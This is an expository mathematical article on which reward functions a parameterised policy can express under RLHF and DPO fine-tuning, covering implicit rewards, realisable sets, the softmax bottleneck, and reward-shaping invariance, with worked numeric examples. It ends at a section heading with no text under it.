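# The geometry of rewards realisable by a parameterised policy in fine-tuning

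## Background: rewards, policies and preference fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning follows pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. It makes responses people like more probable relative to responses they like less. One widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), learns a scoring rule from people's choices and then trains the model against that rule. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on the choices themselves. The theory of both methods treats a fine-tuned model as optimal for some reward function, a rule that gives every response a score. But a model has finitely many adjustable parameters, so it can be optimal for only some reward functions. The geometric questions are which reward functions belong to this set and what training does when the wanted reward lies outside it.

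### Policies and reward vectors

A prompt $x$ is the text a model receives, and a response $y$ is a text it may produce. A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each response a probability for each prompt. The notation $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ means the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ when the model has parameters $\theta$, a list of $d$ numbers. A language model generates a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The base policy $\pi_0$ is the model before preference fine-tuning, with parameters $\theta_0$.

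A reward function gives a number $r(x,y)$ to each prompt-response pair. If prompts and responses have some maximum length, there are finitely many pairs, say $m$ of them, and the reward function is a list of $m$ numbers, called the reward vector. With two prompts and three possible responses to each, $m$ is 6. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) set the problem up this way in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Geometrically, a reward is then a point in $m$-dimensional space, a change to the reward is a direction, and we can ask whether a given point lies on a given surface. For a real model, $m$ is far too large for the vector to be written out.

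### From comparisons to a reward

Rewards for language tasks usually come from human judgment. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early application of RLHF to language models at OpenAI. The team found that people struggled to give text consistent fine-grained scores, so it asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations instead. About 5,000 such choices were enough to teach a model to write in a positive or vividly descriptive style.

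To get from choices to rewards one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It makes the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend on the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

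Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The reward difference is the log-odds of the preference, so the model fixes the scale of the rewards but not their zero point.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is strong. If three equal groups of raters rank three responses as A, B, C, as B, C, A, and as C, A, B, then two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No assignment of rewards to the three responses can reproduce these preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) accepts that Bradley-Terry is not reasonable for data pooled across raters, which any large project has to use, but still adopts it for most of its analysis. The assumption is useful here too because,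 if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, any error that remains with unlimited data and perfect optimisation must come from limits on what the models can express, not from inconsistent preferences.

### Two-stage RLHF

In the first stage of RLHF, developers fit a reward model, typically a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. They choose its parameters to maximise the probability of the observed choices under Bradley-Terry, which means maximising the sum of $\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the response the person preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

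The second stage trains the policy to earn a high reward while staying near the base policy. The measure of nearness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of how much more probable $\pi$ makes them than $\pi_0$ does, on a log scale. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense: from an even split between two responses, a move to 90% and 10% has a divergence of 0.37, while the same pair taken in the other order gives 0.51. RLHF puts the new policy first. The objective is

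$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over prompts and beta ($\beta$) is a positive number that sets the price of moving away. A larger beta keeps the policy closer to the base.

Ziegler and colleagues meant the penalty to preserve some variety in the responses and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model had training data and is therefore still reliable. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the goal, because the labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

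### The optimum for an unrestricted policy

Now suppose that the policy is unrestricted, meaning that it can set the probability of every response to every prompt independently (papers call such a policy tabular). Each prompt is then a separate problem, and the problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by an exponential in the reward and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

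$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Put this expression for $r$ into the objective for a single prompt. The base probabilities cancel, and what remains is

$$J_x(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

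The policy appears only in the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the unique optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this identity to recast reward maximisation as matching a target distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form in control theory to Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and remarks that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it.

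One prompt with two responses, A and B, illustrates the formula. The base policy gives A probability 0.2 and B probability 0.8, the rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, and beta is 0.5. The exponential factors are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and 1, so the weights are 1.478 and 0.8, their sum $Z$ is 2.278, and the optimal policy gives A probability 0.649. Its expected reward is 0.649 and its penalty is $0.5\times 0.474$, so it scores 0.412, which is exactly $\beta\log Z$. The base policy scores 0.2. Always answering A scores slightly less, 0.195, because the penalty of 0.805 offsets most of the reward of 1. With beta at 5, the optimal policy would stay close to the base policy, giving A probability 0.234. With beta at 0.1, it would answer A almost always.

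### The implicit reward and prompt-only shifts

The rearranged formula above runs from the optimal policy back to the reward. Given any policy $\pi$ that leaves no response at zero probability, one can compute

$$\hat r_\pi(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

the implicit reward of that policy. In the example it is 0.588 for A and −0.412 for B. The rewards that went in were 1 and 0, so the inversion has returned both of them lowered by 0.412, the missing $\beta\log Z(x)$.

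The missing amount changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy, because it is the same for every response to the prompt. Adding the same number to the reward of every response to one prompt is called a prompt-only shift. In the example, adding 5 to both rewards makes them 6 and 5. The difference is still 1, so people still prefer A with probability 73%. Both exponential factors and $Z$ are multiplied by $e^{10}$, so the optimal probability of A is still 0.649. The objective also shows that the optimum is unchanged, without any formula for it, because the shift adds 5 to every policy's score and so cannot change which policy scores best. This argument also holds when the policy is restricted. Adding 5 to A's reward alone would change both the preferences and the optimum.

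If we plot the reward of A on one axis and the reward of B on the other, the reward vectors (1, 0), (6, 5) and (0.588, −0.412) lie on one line at 45 degrees, and every point on that line has the same optimal policy. With many prompts, we can add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing the optimal policy. Only reward differences within a prompt matter, so it makes sense to treat two reward vectors as the same if they differ only by such shifts. With this convention and an unrestricted policy, rewards and policies match one to one, since every reward has one optimal policy and every policy with no zero probabilities is optimal for its own implicit reward.

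### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues turned this correspondence into a training method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). If every reward is the implicit reward of some policy, up to a shift that preferences ignore, then there is no need to fit a reward model first and a policy afterwards. One can write the Bradley-Terry probability in terms of the policy, where $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels from the difference, and fit the policy to the choices directly. The DPO loss is

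$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

with the average taken over the comparisons in the data. It is the reward-model loss from the first stage of RLHF with the implicit reward in place of the reward model. At the start of training the policy equals the base policy, every implicit reward is zero, and the loss is $\log 2$ on each comparison. In the example, unlimited comparisons in which people choose A over B 73% of the time bring the loss to its minimum where the implicit rewards differ by 1. That happens when A has probability 0.649, the RLHF optimum again.

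DPO is attractive in practice because it is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons. The second stage of RLHF, by contrast, has to generate new responses throughout training, score them with the reward model and keep the KL penalty under control.

### Where the unrestricted policy comes in

The derivation of DPO assumes that the formula for $\pi_r$ gives the solution of the RLHF problem, which is true only if the policy can take that form. Gopalan, in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk on the same work, describes the ideal model behind this step as one in which each output probability can be changed without affecting any other. Real models share parameters across all prompts and responses, so making one answer more likely will generally change the probabilities of many others.

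Language models have far fewer parameters than possible responses. The main model of Ziegler and colleagues had 774 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and in the style tasks it wrote continuations of 24 tokens. There are about $7\times10^{112}$ sequences of that length, and an unrestricted policy would need nearly that many free parameters for a single prompt. More recent models have many more parameters, but they also write much longer responses, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length.

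A count like this proves only that most reward vectors are unrealisable. The rewards people care about are not random lists of numbers, so they may still be realisable. For a reward that measured positive sentiment, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the score of the unrestricted optimum by drawing many continuations from the base model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. A model with 124 million parameters fell well short of that score after two million training episodes, but longer training closed most of the gap. This is mildly encouraging for one simple reward. However, the estimate was feasible only at small KL divergences, and two policies can earn similar scores while giving individual responses different probabilities.

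DPO also depends on the assumption more than RLHF does. The identity $J_x(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$ holds for every policy, so even if the model cannot express $\pi_r$, the second stage of RLHF still has a sensible target, which is the expressible policy with the smallest KL divergence to $\pi_r$, averaged over prompts. RLHF does need a reward model that can represent the true reward, whereas DPO needs the model to be able to express the optimal policy itself. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods return the same policy when the reward models and the policies cover the same reward functions and the best-fitting policies lie inside the policy class. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, argue that such conditions often fail in practice, for instance when limited computing power forces developers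 to restrict the policy heavily. When the conditions fail, the equivalence is unproven, and DPO can return a policy with a lower expected reward than the base policy it started from.

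## The set of rewards a policy can express

Each setting of the parameters $\theta$ gives a policy $\pi_\theta$, and each policy has an implicit reward, written $\hat r_\theta^{\,\beta}$ at penalty $\beta$. The map from $\theta$ to $\hat r_\theta^{\,\beta}$ takes parameter vectors with $d$ entries to reward vectors with $m$ entries.

The realisable set $\mathcal{R}^\beta$ consists of every reward vector that this map produces for some $\theta$, and every vector that differs from one of those only by a constant for each prompt. A reward is in the set exactly when some $\theta$ yields the policy that is optimal for that reward among all possible policies. The zero reward is always in the set, because the base parameters $\theta_0$ produce it.

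The definition has to include the shifts. For any policy, the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ over responses drawn from the base policy is exactly 1, because the base probabilities cancel and the policy's own probabilities sum to 1. Without shifts, the implicit rewards therefore never fill the $m$-dimensional space, even for an unrestricted policy. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining the class through reward differences between two responses to the same prompt, which shifts do not affect. With $q$ prompts, the shifts take up $q$ dimensions and leave $m-q$ for the reward differences. For example, two prompts with three responses each give six dimensions, four of which describe reward differences.

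### Counting dimensions

A smooth map from a $d$-dimensional space cannot produce a set with more than $d$ dimensions. If $d$ is smaller than $m-q$, the realisable set has zero volume, like a sheet of paper in a room, and a reward vector drawn at random from any continuous distribution lies outside it with probability one. Gopalan and colleagues describe the set as a $d$-dimensional manifold, meaning a smooth surface without corners or crossings, but $d$ is only an upper bound on its dimension because some parameters may be redundant. For example, if one parameter adds the same number to every logit (the unnormalised log-probability of an option), changing it has no effect on the policy, and the set has at most $d-1$ dimensions.

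Redundancy that is the same everywhere only lowers the dimension of the surface. The surface can stop being smooth when two isolated parameter values give the same policy. For example, suppose there is one prompt, three responses and one parameter, with logits $(\theta^2-1,\ \theta^3-\theta,\ 0)$. Both $\theta=1$ and $\theta=-1$ make all three logits zero, so both give the uniform policy. Between these two values the rewards trace a loop, and the curve crosses itself at the zero reward. The two branches pass through the crossing in the directions $(1,1,0)$ and $(-1,1,0)$, so the curve has no single tangent line there. If the base policy is at $\theta=1$, small parameter changes produce only rewards close to the first branch. Small rewards on the second branch are also realisable, but the parameters that express them lie near $-1$.

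Theoretical work on DPO often assumes these limits away. Viano and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy for every reward function within some bounded range, and they call the assumption standard. These rewards fill a box with $m-q$ dimensions, so a smoothly parameterised policy needs at least that many parameters to satisfy the assumption. In effect, the assumption makes the policy unrestricted again. It also weakens the resulting guarantees, because the error bound they quote for DPO grows with the logarithm of the number of policies in the class.

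### How the set changes with beta

Beta enters the implicit reward only as a factor in front, so

$$\mathcal{R}^\beta = \beta\,\mathcal{R}^1 .$$

A reward $r$ is realisable at penalty $\beta$ exactly when $r/\beta$ is realisable at penalty 1, so the realisable set at penalty 10 is the set at penalty 1 stretched tenfold away from the zero reward. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) use the same rescaling in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* to set the penalty to 1 throughout, because dividing both the reward and the penalty weight by $\beta$ does not change the optimal policy.

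Raising $\beta$ therefore magnifies the part of $\mathcal{R}^1$ around the base policy. At $\beta=100$, a reward with entries around 1 corresponds to a piece of $\mathcal{R}^1$ only about 0.01 across, and a smooth surface is nearly flat at that scale. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a linear approximation to the set becomes arbitrarily accurate as $\beta$ grows. The approximating set is the tangent space at the base policy, which does not depend on $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ adds no dimensions to this space, so it cannot bring in a reward that lies outside it.

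### Three classes of policy

For an unrestricted policy, the realisable set contains every reward vector, because rewards and policies then match one to one up to prompt-only shifts.

A log-linear policy starts from a fixed list of $d$ features $\phi(x,y)$, numbers that describe a response to a prompt, and reweights the base policy by them:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle}}{Z_\theta(x)},$$

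where $\langle\theta,\phi\rangle$ is the sum of each parameter times its feature. This is the class that Li and colleagues study. Its implicit reward is $\beta\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle - \beta\log Z_\theta(x)$, and the second term is a prompt-only shift. What remains is a weighted sum of features, so the realisable set is the flat subspace that the features span. Stretching a subspace gives the same subspace, and the set is the same at every beta.

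Suppose the features are the response's length and its number of exclamation marks. The policy can express any reward that is a weighted sum of the two, with the same weights for every prompt. It cannot express a reward that favours short replies to greetings and long replies to history questions. Adding a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as the prompt's length, does not expand the set of rewards the policy can express.

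The features also determine which responses can receive different rewards. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example for reward models that also applies to policies. Three responses have the binary features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With the first feature alone, the first and third responses always receive equal rewards. With both features, a log-linear policy gives the rewards $(\theta_1, \theta_2, \theta_1+\theta_2)$ when beta is 1. Subtracting the third entry from all three leaves $(-\theta_2, -\theta_1, 0)$, where the first two entries can be any pair of numbers. These two features can therefore express every reward over the three responses to one prompt, up to an added constant.

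Li and colleagues assume that the feature vectors of the responses to a prompt are linearly independent, which makes every reward for that prompt, considered alone, realisable. This requires at least as many features as responses, and language has far too many possible responses for that. They also assume that the true reward is linear in the features, so misspecification does not arise in their analysis.

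A neural softmax policy takes its logits from a neural network $f_\theta(x,y)$. Up to shifts, its implicit reward is $\beta\,(f_\theta(x,y)-f_{\theta_0}(x,y))$. Because the network's output is nonlinear in its parameters, the realisable set is generally curved. But the set can still be straight when the logits are nonlinear in $\theta$. For example, the logits $(\theta^3,-\theta^3,0)$ trace a straight line.

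When the set of realisable rewards is curved rather than a flat subspace, the sum of two realisable rewards is no longer guaranteed to be realisable. For example, a model may be able to express a reward for politeness and a reward for brevity, each exactly, but not their sum.

### Two examples with three responses

Both examples have one prompt, three responses, one parameter, and a base policy at $\theta=0$ that gives each response probability 1/3. Subtracting the third response's reward from all three entries makes the last entry zero, so a reward can be plotted as a point in a plane.

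The logits $(\theta,-\theta,0)$ come from Gopalan and colleagues. The implicit reward is

$$\hat r_\theta^{\,\beta} = \beta(\theta,-\theta,0) - \beta\log\frac{1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}}{3}\,(1,1,1).$$

With $\beta=1$ and $\theta=1$ this is $(0.691, -1.309, -0.309)$, which is $(1, -1, 0)$ lowered by 0.309. As $\theta$ varies, the uncorrected vectors trace a curve in three dimensions. Removing the shift turns this curve into the straight line through the origin and $(1,-1,0)$, for any $\beta$. Up to a constant shift, the line contains the rewards for which the third response scores exactly halfway between the other two. The policy can express the reward $(2, 0, 1)$, with $\theta = 1/\beta$, but not $(1, 2, 0)$, whose third score is 0 rather than the required 1.5. The policy can rank the responses 1, 3, 2 or 2, 3, 1, but it cannot produce the other four strict rankings, including the ranking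 2, 1, 3 implied by $(1, 2, 0)$.

Now change the logits to $(\theta,\theta^2,0)$ and write $u=\beta\theta$. Up to a shift, the implicit reward is

$$\Big(u,\ \frac{u^2}{\beta},\ 0\Big),$$

a parabola that touches the horizontal axis at the base policy. At $u=1$ its height is 1 when beta is 1, 0.1 when beta is 10, and 0.01 when beta is 100. Over any fixed range of $u$ the curve flattens towards the line through $(1,0,0)$ as beta grows. It never becomes that line, and at $u=\beta$ its height is still $\beta$.

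In this example, whether a reward is realisable depends on beta. The reward (1, 2, 0) needs $u=1$ and $1/\beta=2$, so it lies on the curve only when $\beta=0.5$, with $\theta=2$. The doubled reward (2, 4, 0) is realisable only if beta doubles too. The ranking of the responses also changes along the curve. From best to worst, it is 1, 2, 3 for $u$ between 0 and $\beta$; 2, 1, 3 for $u$ above $\beta$; and 2, 3, 1 for negative $u$. No choice of $\theta$ and beta makes the third response better than the second, because $\theta^2$ is never negative.

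### Rewards for text written token by token

So far each response has been a single option with its own logit. A language model builds a response from tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the implicit reward of a response $y$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is

$$\hat r_\theta^{\,\beta}(x,y) = \sum_{t\le T} \beta\,\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],$$

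where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what each term means when the policy is optimal. For a reward that arrives only with the complete response, define the value of a prompt plus a partial response as

$$V(x,y_{\le t}) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big],$$

with the average taken over the ways the base policy might complete the response. The value of the complete response is its reward, and the value of the prompt alone is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Each token's term is the value after that token minus the value before it. Added up, the intermediate values cancel and leave $r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$, as before.

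Suppose responses consist of two tokens, each a or b, the base policy picks each token by a fair coin flip, and beta is 1. The response aa earns a reward of 1, and the other responses earn 0. The value is 0.357 at the start, 0.620 after a first a, and 0 after a first b. In the response aa, the first token contributes 0.263 and the second 0.380, for a total of 0.643, which is 1 minus 0.357. In the response ab, the first token also contributes 0.263, although the response earns nothing, and the second contributes −0.620. A token's term therefore reflects both the token's own worth and what is likely to follow it.

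Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with Bradley-Terry preferences can be represented in this token-by-token form. Their theorem allows any policy, with no limit on the parameters, so it is the token-sequence counterpart of the one-to-one match between rewards and unrestricted policies. They also examined the individual terms in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. When they inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job title into a correct summary, the terms changed mainly at the erroneous tokens. The evidence is qualitative and comes from a handful of examples, but it suggests that the split across tokens can carry information even though DPO compares only whole responses.

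Writing token by token can also bend a set that would otherwise be flat. Keep the two-token responses and the uniform base policy, and let a single parameter $\theta$ be the logit of a second a after a first a, with every other logit fixed at zero. Each logit is linear in $\theta$. The implicit rewards of aa, ab, ba and bb are $\beta$ times

$$(\theta - L,\ -L,\ 0,\ 0), \qquad L=\log\frac{1+e^\theta}{2},$$

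which is a curve. The term $L$ normalises the second token's probabilities after a first a. It does not apply to responses that begin with b, so it is not a prompt-only shift and we cannot drop it. The curve also has a ceiling. The policy begins with a half of the time, so it can at most double the probability of aa, and the reward of aa relative to ba never reaches $\beta\log 2$. For the same reason, a language model in which training adjusts only the last layer is log-linear at each token but generally not over whole responses.

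### The width of the last layer

In a standard language model, the network condenses the prompt and the tokens so far into a list of $k$ numbers, the last hidden layer, then multiplies this list by an output matrix to get one logit for each of the $N$ tokens in the vocabulary. Usually $k$ is much smaller than $N$, which restricts the next-token probabilities the model can produce. This restriction is called the softmax bottleneck, after the softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities.

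The logits form a table with a row for every possible text so far and a column for every token. This table is the product of a matrix with $k$ columns and a matrix with $k$ rows, so its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most $k$. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts a constant from each row, which raises the rank by at most one. The implicit rewards of single tokens are beta times the difference between two such tables, one for the fine-tuned policy and one for the base policy. Apart from a constant in each row, this difference has rank at most $2k$, or at most $k$ if fine-tuning leaves the output matrix unchanged. With the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens that Ziegler and colleagues used and a last layer of, say, 1,280 numbers, the policy can express at most 2,560 independent patterns of next-token reward, compared with 50,256 for an unrestricted policy.

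The example with logits $(\theta,-\theta,0)$ is a small case of a bottleneck. The vocabulary has three tokens, the last layer has width 1 and holds the number $\theta$, and the output weights are fixed at 1, −1 and 0. The third token can never be the most probable, because its weight lies between the other two.

When training can change the output matrix, however, the bottleneck does not limit any single row. The model can produce any next-token probabilities after one particular text, but it cannot set them independently after many thousands of different texts. A bound on the next-token table also does not give the same bound for whole responses, because their rewards add up contributions from many rows with different normalising terms. For whole responses the general limit is still $d$, and the number of directions trained models use has to be measured.

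### Targets that no standard autoregressive model matches

A policy may also lack the memory needed to express a reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives an example using the 27 three-token sequences over a vocabulary of three, with a reward of 1 when the first token equals the last. The policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. The first and last tokens are therefore independent given the middle token, but the reward depends on whether they match. The bigram policy has 14 free parameters, while an unrestricted policy over the 27 sequences has 26.

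Modern language models can read everything they have written so far, but looking ahead is harder. An optimal policy needs the value $V$ at every token, and $V$ averages over all possible continuations. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this difficulty with a filter that rejects any text containing the word "malaria". The ideal target keeps the base policy's relative probabilities for all the remaining texts. To match it, a model has to make sentences about mosquitoes and rising risks less likely well before the word would appear. Blocking the word only when it comes up leaves those openings as common as before and gives a different distribution. Kim and colleagues know of no way to match this target with a neural language model, though they do not prove it impossible. An exact solution exists for an $n$-gram model, which looks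 back only a fixed number of tokens.

A proof exists for some other properties that are easy to check. It applies to standard autoregressive models, which compute each next-token probability in time polynomial in the length of the text. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) considers texts that consist of a logical formula followed by true-or-false values for its variables, and keeps only those whose values make the formula true. Checking one text is quick. From any formula $F$, one can build the new formula "either the extra variable $A$ is false, or $F$ holds". The new formula always has a solution, since $A$ can be false, but it has a solution in which $A$ is true exactly when $F$ has a solution. So if the value of $A$ comes first after the formula, the probability that it is "true" is positive exactly when $F$ is solvable. A model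 that matched the target would decide the solvability of every formula in the time it takes to predict one token.

Most computer scientists believe that fast decisions of this kind are impossible, though nobody has proved it. Lin and colleagues assume a strong version of that belief, in which fast decisions remain impossible even with parameters tailored to each text length, as long as the number of parameters grows only polynomially. Under this assumption, more data or longer training makes no difference. They also show that for some targets a model cannot even approximate the non-zero next-token probabilities to within a constant factor. Kim and colleagues adapt the argument to fine-tuning. They show that if P differs from NP, then for some standard base model and some quick check, no standard autoregressive model can represent the filtered distribution exactly.

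These filtered targets give rejected texts probability zero, which would require a reward of minus infinity, so no reward vector corresponds to them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for a yes-or-no reward, the filtered distribution is the limit of the optimal policy as beta goes to zero. At a fixed beta, the optimal policy can be much easier to approximate. Suppose the base policy guesses the values of 100 variables by coin flips, one combination out of $2^{100}$ is correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. With beta at 0.1, the optimal policy makes the correct answer about 22,000 times more likely than the base policy does, but its probability is still near $10^{-26}$, so the base policy is practically optimal. The optimal policy gives the correct answer half of the probability only when beta falls to about 0.014. An exact match would be hard at either value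 of beta, because the exact next-token probabilities depend on how many solutions the formula has. A close approximation becomes hard in this example only when the reward is large compared with beta.

There are ways around the limit, but each has a drawback. Sampling from the base model until a text passes the check reproduces the filtered distribution exactly, but takes very long when few texts pass. Lin and colleagues prove that a model also becomes much more powerful if it may write hidden text before its visible answer, for instance to work out a solution. Hidden text after the answer adds nothing. A model that reasons first can therefore express rewards over answers that a model answering directly cannot, but the probability of an answer becomes a sum over every hidden text that could have led to it. That sum may be intractable, and without it the implicit reward of the answer alone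 cannot be computed. The implicit reward of the reasoning and the answer together remains a simple sum over tokens.

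## Which reward changes move the policy near the base model

A reward outside the realisable set still affects training because part of it moves the parameters. Near the base policy, every reward vector is the sum of a part that moves the policy and a part that does not. For an unrestricted policy, the part with no effect consists of reward shifts that depend only on the prompt. For a policy with fewer parameters, it also includes reward changes that people would notice and that alter their preferences.

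### Reward changes that affect no policy

In problems with several steps, a larger family of reward changes leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as prompt-only shifts do. Suppose an agent earns a reward for each move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, and future rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Potential-based shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for every move, where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, prove that this preserves the optimal policies and that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of added reward is guaranteed to do so. For example, a bonus for every step towards a goal, with no penalty for steps away from it, does not have this form, and an agent can collect it forever by moving back and forth.

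In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, each token is a move, and rewards are usually not discounted, so $\gamma=1$. If the potential is zero for complete responses, the terms that shaping adds along a response cancel except for $-\Phi(x)$. Shaping therefore moves reward between tokens and changes the response's total only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. The token-by-token implicit reward is a shaped reward whose potential is the value function $V$, set to zero for complete responses. In the earlier example where only the response aa earns a reward, the original rewards for its two tokens are 0 and 1. Shaping turns them into $0+0.620-0.357=0.263$ and $1-0.620=0.380$, the two terms of the implicit reward.

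In text generation, shaping is the only reward change that leaves the optimal policy under a KL penalty unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that the optimal policy under an entropy bonus determines the reward up to shaping and changes that preserve each action's expected reward over the possible next states. A token leads to only one next state, so preserving the expected reward means preserving the reward itself. The result also holds for a KL penalty, which is an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of $\beta\log\pi_0$.

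Without any penalty, far more reward changes leave the optimal policy unchanged. For example, with two responses, the rewards (1, 0) and (2, 0) both lead the optimal policy to always choose the first response. With a beta of 1 and a base policy that chooses each response half the time, the optimal policy chooses the first response 73% of the time under (1, 0) and 88% of the time under (2, 0).

Skalse and colleagues also show that Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward of every reachable move up to shaping by a potential. This potential must have the same value at every starting state because their comparisons can involve two different starting states. Preference data for language models compare responses to one prompt, which leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. For an unrestricted policy, the reward changes that preserve all preferences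 are therefore exactly those that preserve the optimal policy. With a restricted policy, some reward changes alter the preferences without moving the policy.

### Score functions and null directions

The score function of a response is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the parameters. At the base policy it is

$$s(x,y) = \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_0},$$

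a list of $d$ numbers, each of which gives the rate at which the log-probability rises as one parameter increases. Gopalan and colleagues put these lists side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$, with $d$ rows and one column for each of the $m$ prompt-response pairs. A second matrix, $D$, is diagonal. Its entry for a pair is $\rho(x)\,\pi_0(y\mid x)$, the frequency of the prompt times the base probability of the response. All these entries are taken to be positive.

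The expected reward of a policy is $\sum_{x,y}\rho(x)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of the expected reward at the base policy is

$$\sum_{x,y}\rho(x)\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,s(x,y) = A D r .$$

Each response pulls the parameters in the direction that makes it more probable, with a force equal to its reward times its frequency.

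The score functions for any one prompt average to zero under the base policy, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. A prompt-only shift multiplies this zero average by a constant, so it adds nothing to $ADr$. More generally, a change $\delta$ to the reward leaves the gradient as it was when

$$A D\delta = \mathbb{E}_0\big[\delta(x,y)\,s(x,y)\big] = 0,$$

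where $\mathbb{E}_0$ averages over prompts and over responses from the base policy. Such a $\delta$ is a null direction. Because the score functions average to zero, the condition means that $\delta$ is uncorrelated with every entry of the score function.

Suppose a log-linear policy has one feature, the length of the response in words. Its score function is the length minus the average length for that prompt. The reward is 1 for a factually accurate response and 0 for an inaccurate one. If accurate and inaccurate responses from the base policy are equally long on average, the reward is a null direction and training doesn't change the policy. Suppose instead that half the responses are accurate, that accurate responses average 120 words and inaccurate ones 100, and that the overall standard deviation is 50 words. The reward then has a covariance of 5 with length, and training with a beta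 of 1 makes responses about 5 words longer and raises accuracy from 50% to about 51%.

Because prompts share parameters, a reward's effects on different prompts can also cancel. Suppose length is still the only feature, and half the prompts are greetings and half are history questions. The reward subtracts 0.01 per word on greetings and adds 0.01 per word on history questions. If reply lengths vary equally on both kinds of prompt, the two effects cancel and the reward is null, even though it favours shorter replies to greetings and longer answers on history. If replies to greetings vary by only 10 words and answers on history by 100, the policy behaves as if longer replies earned about 0.0098 per word everywhere. Replies to greetings then get longer, even though the reward penalises their length. Whether a reward change is null therefore depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model.

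### The tangent space

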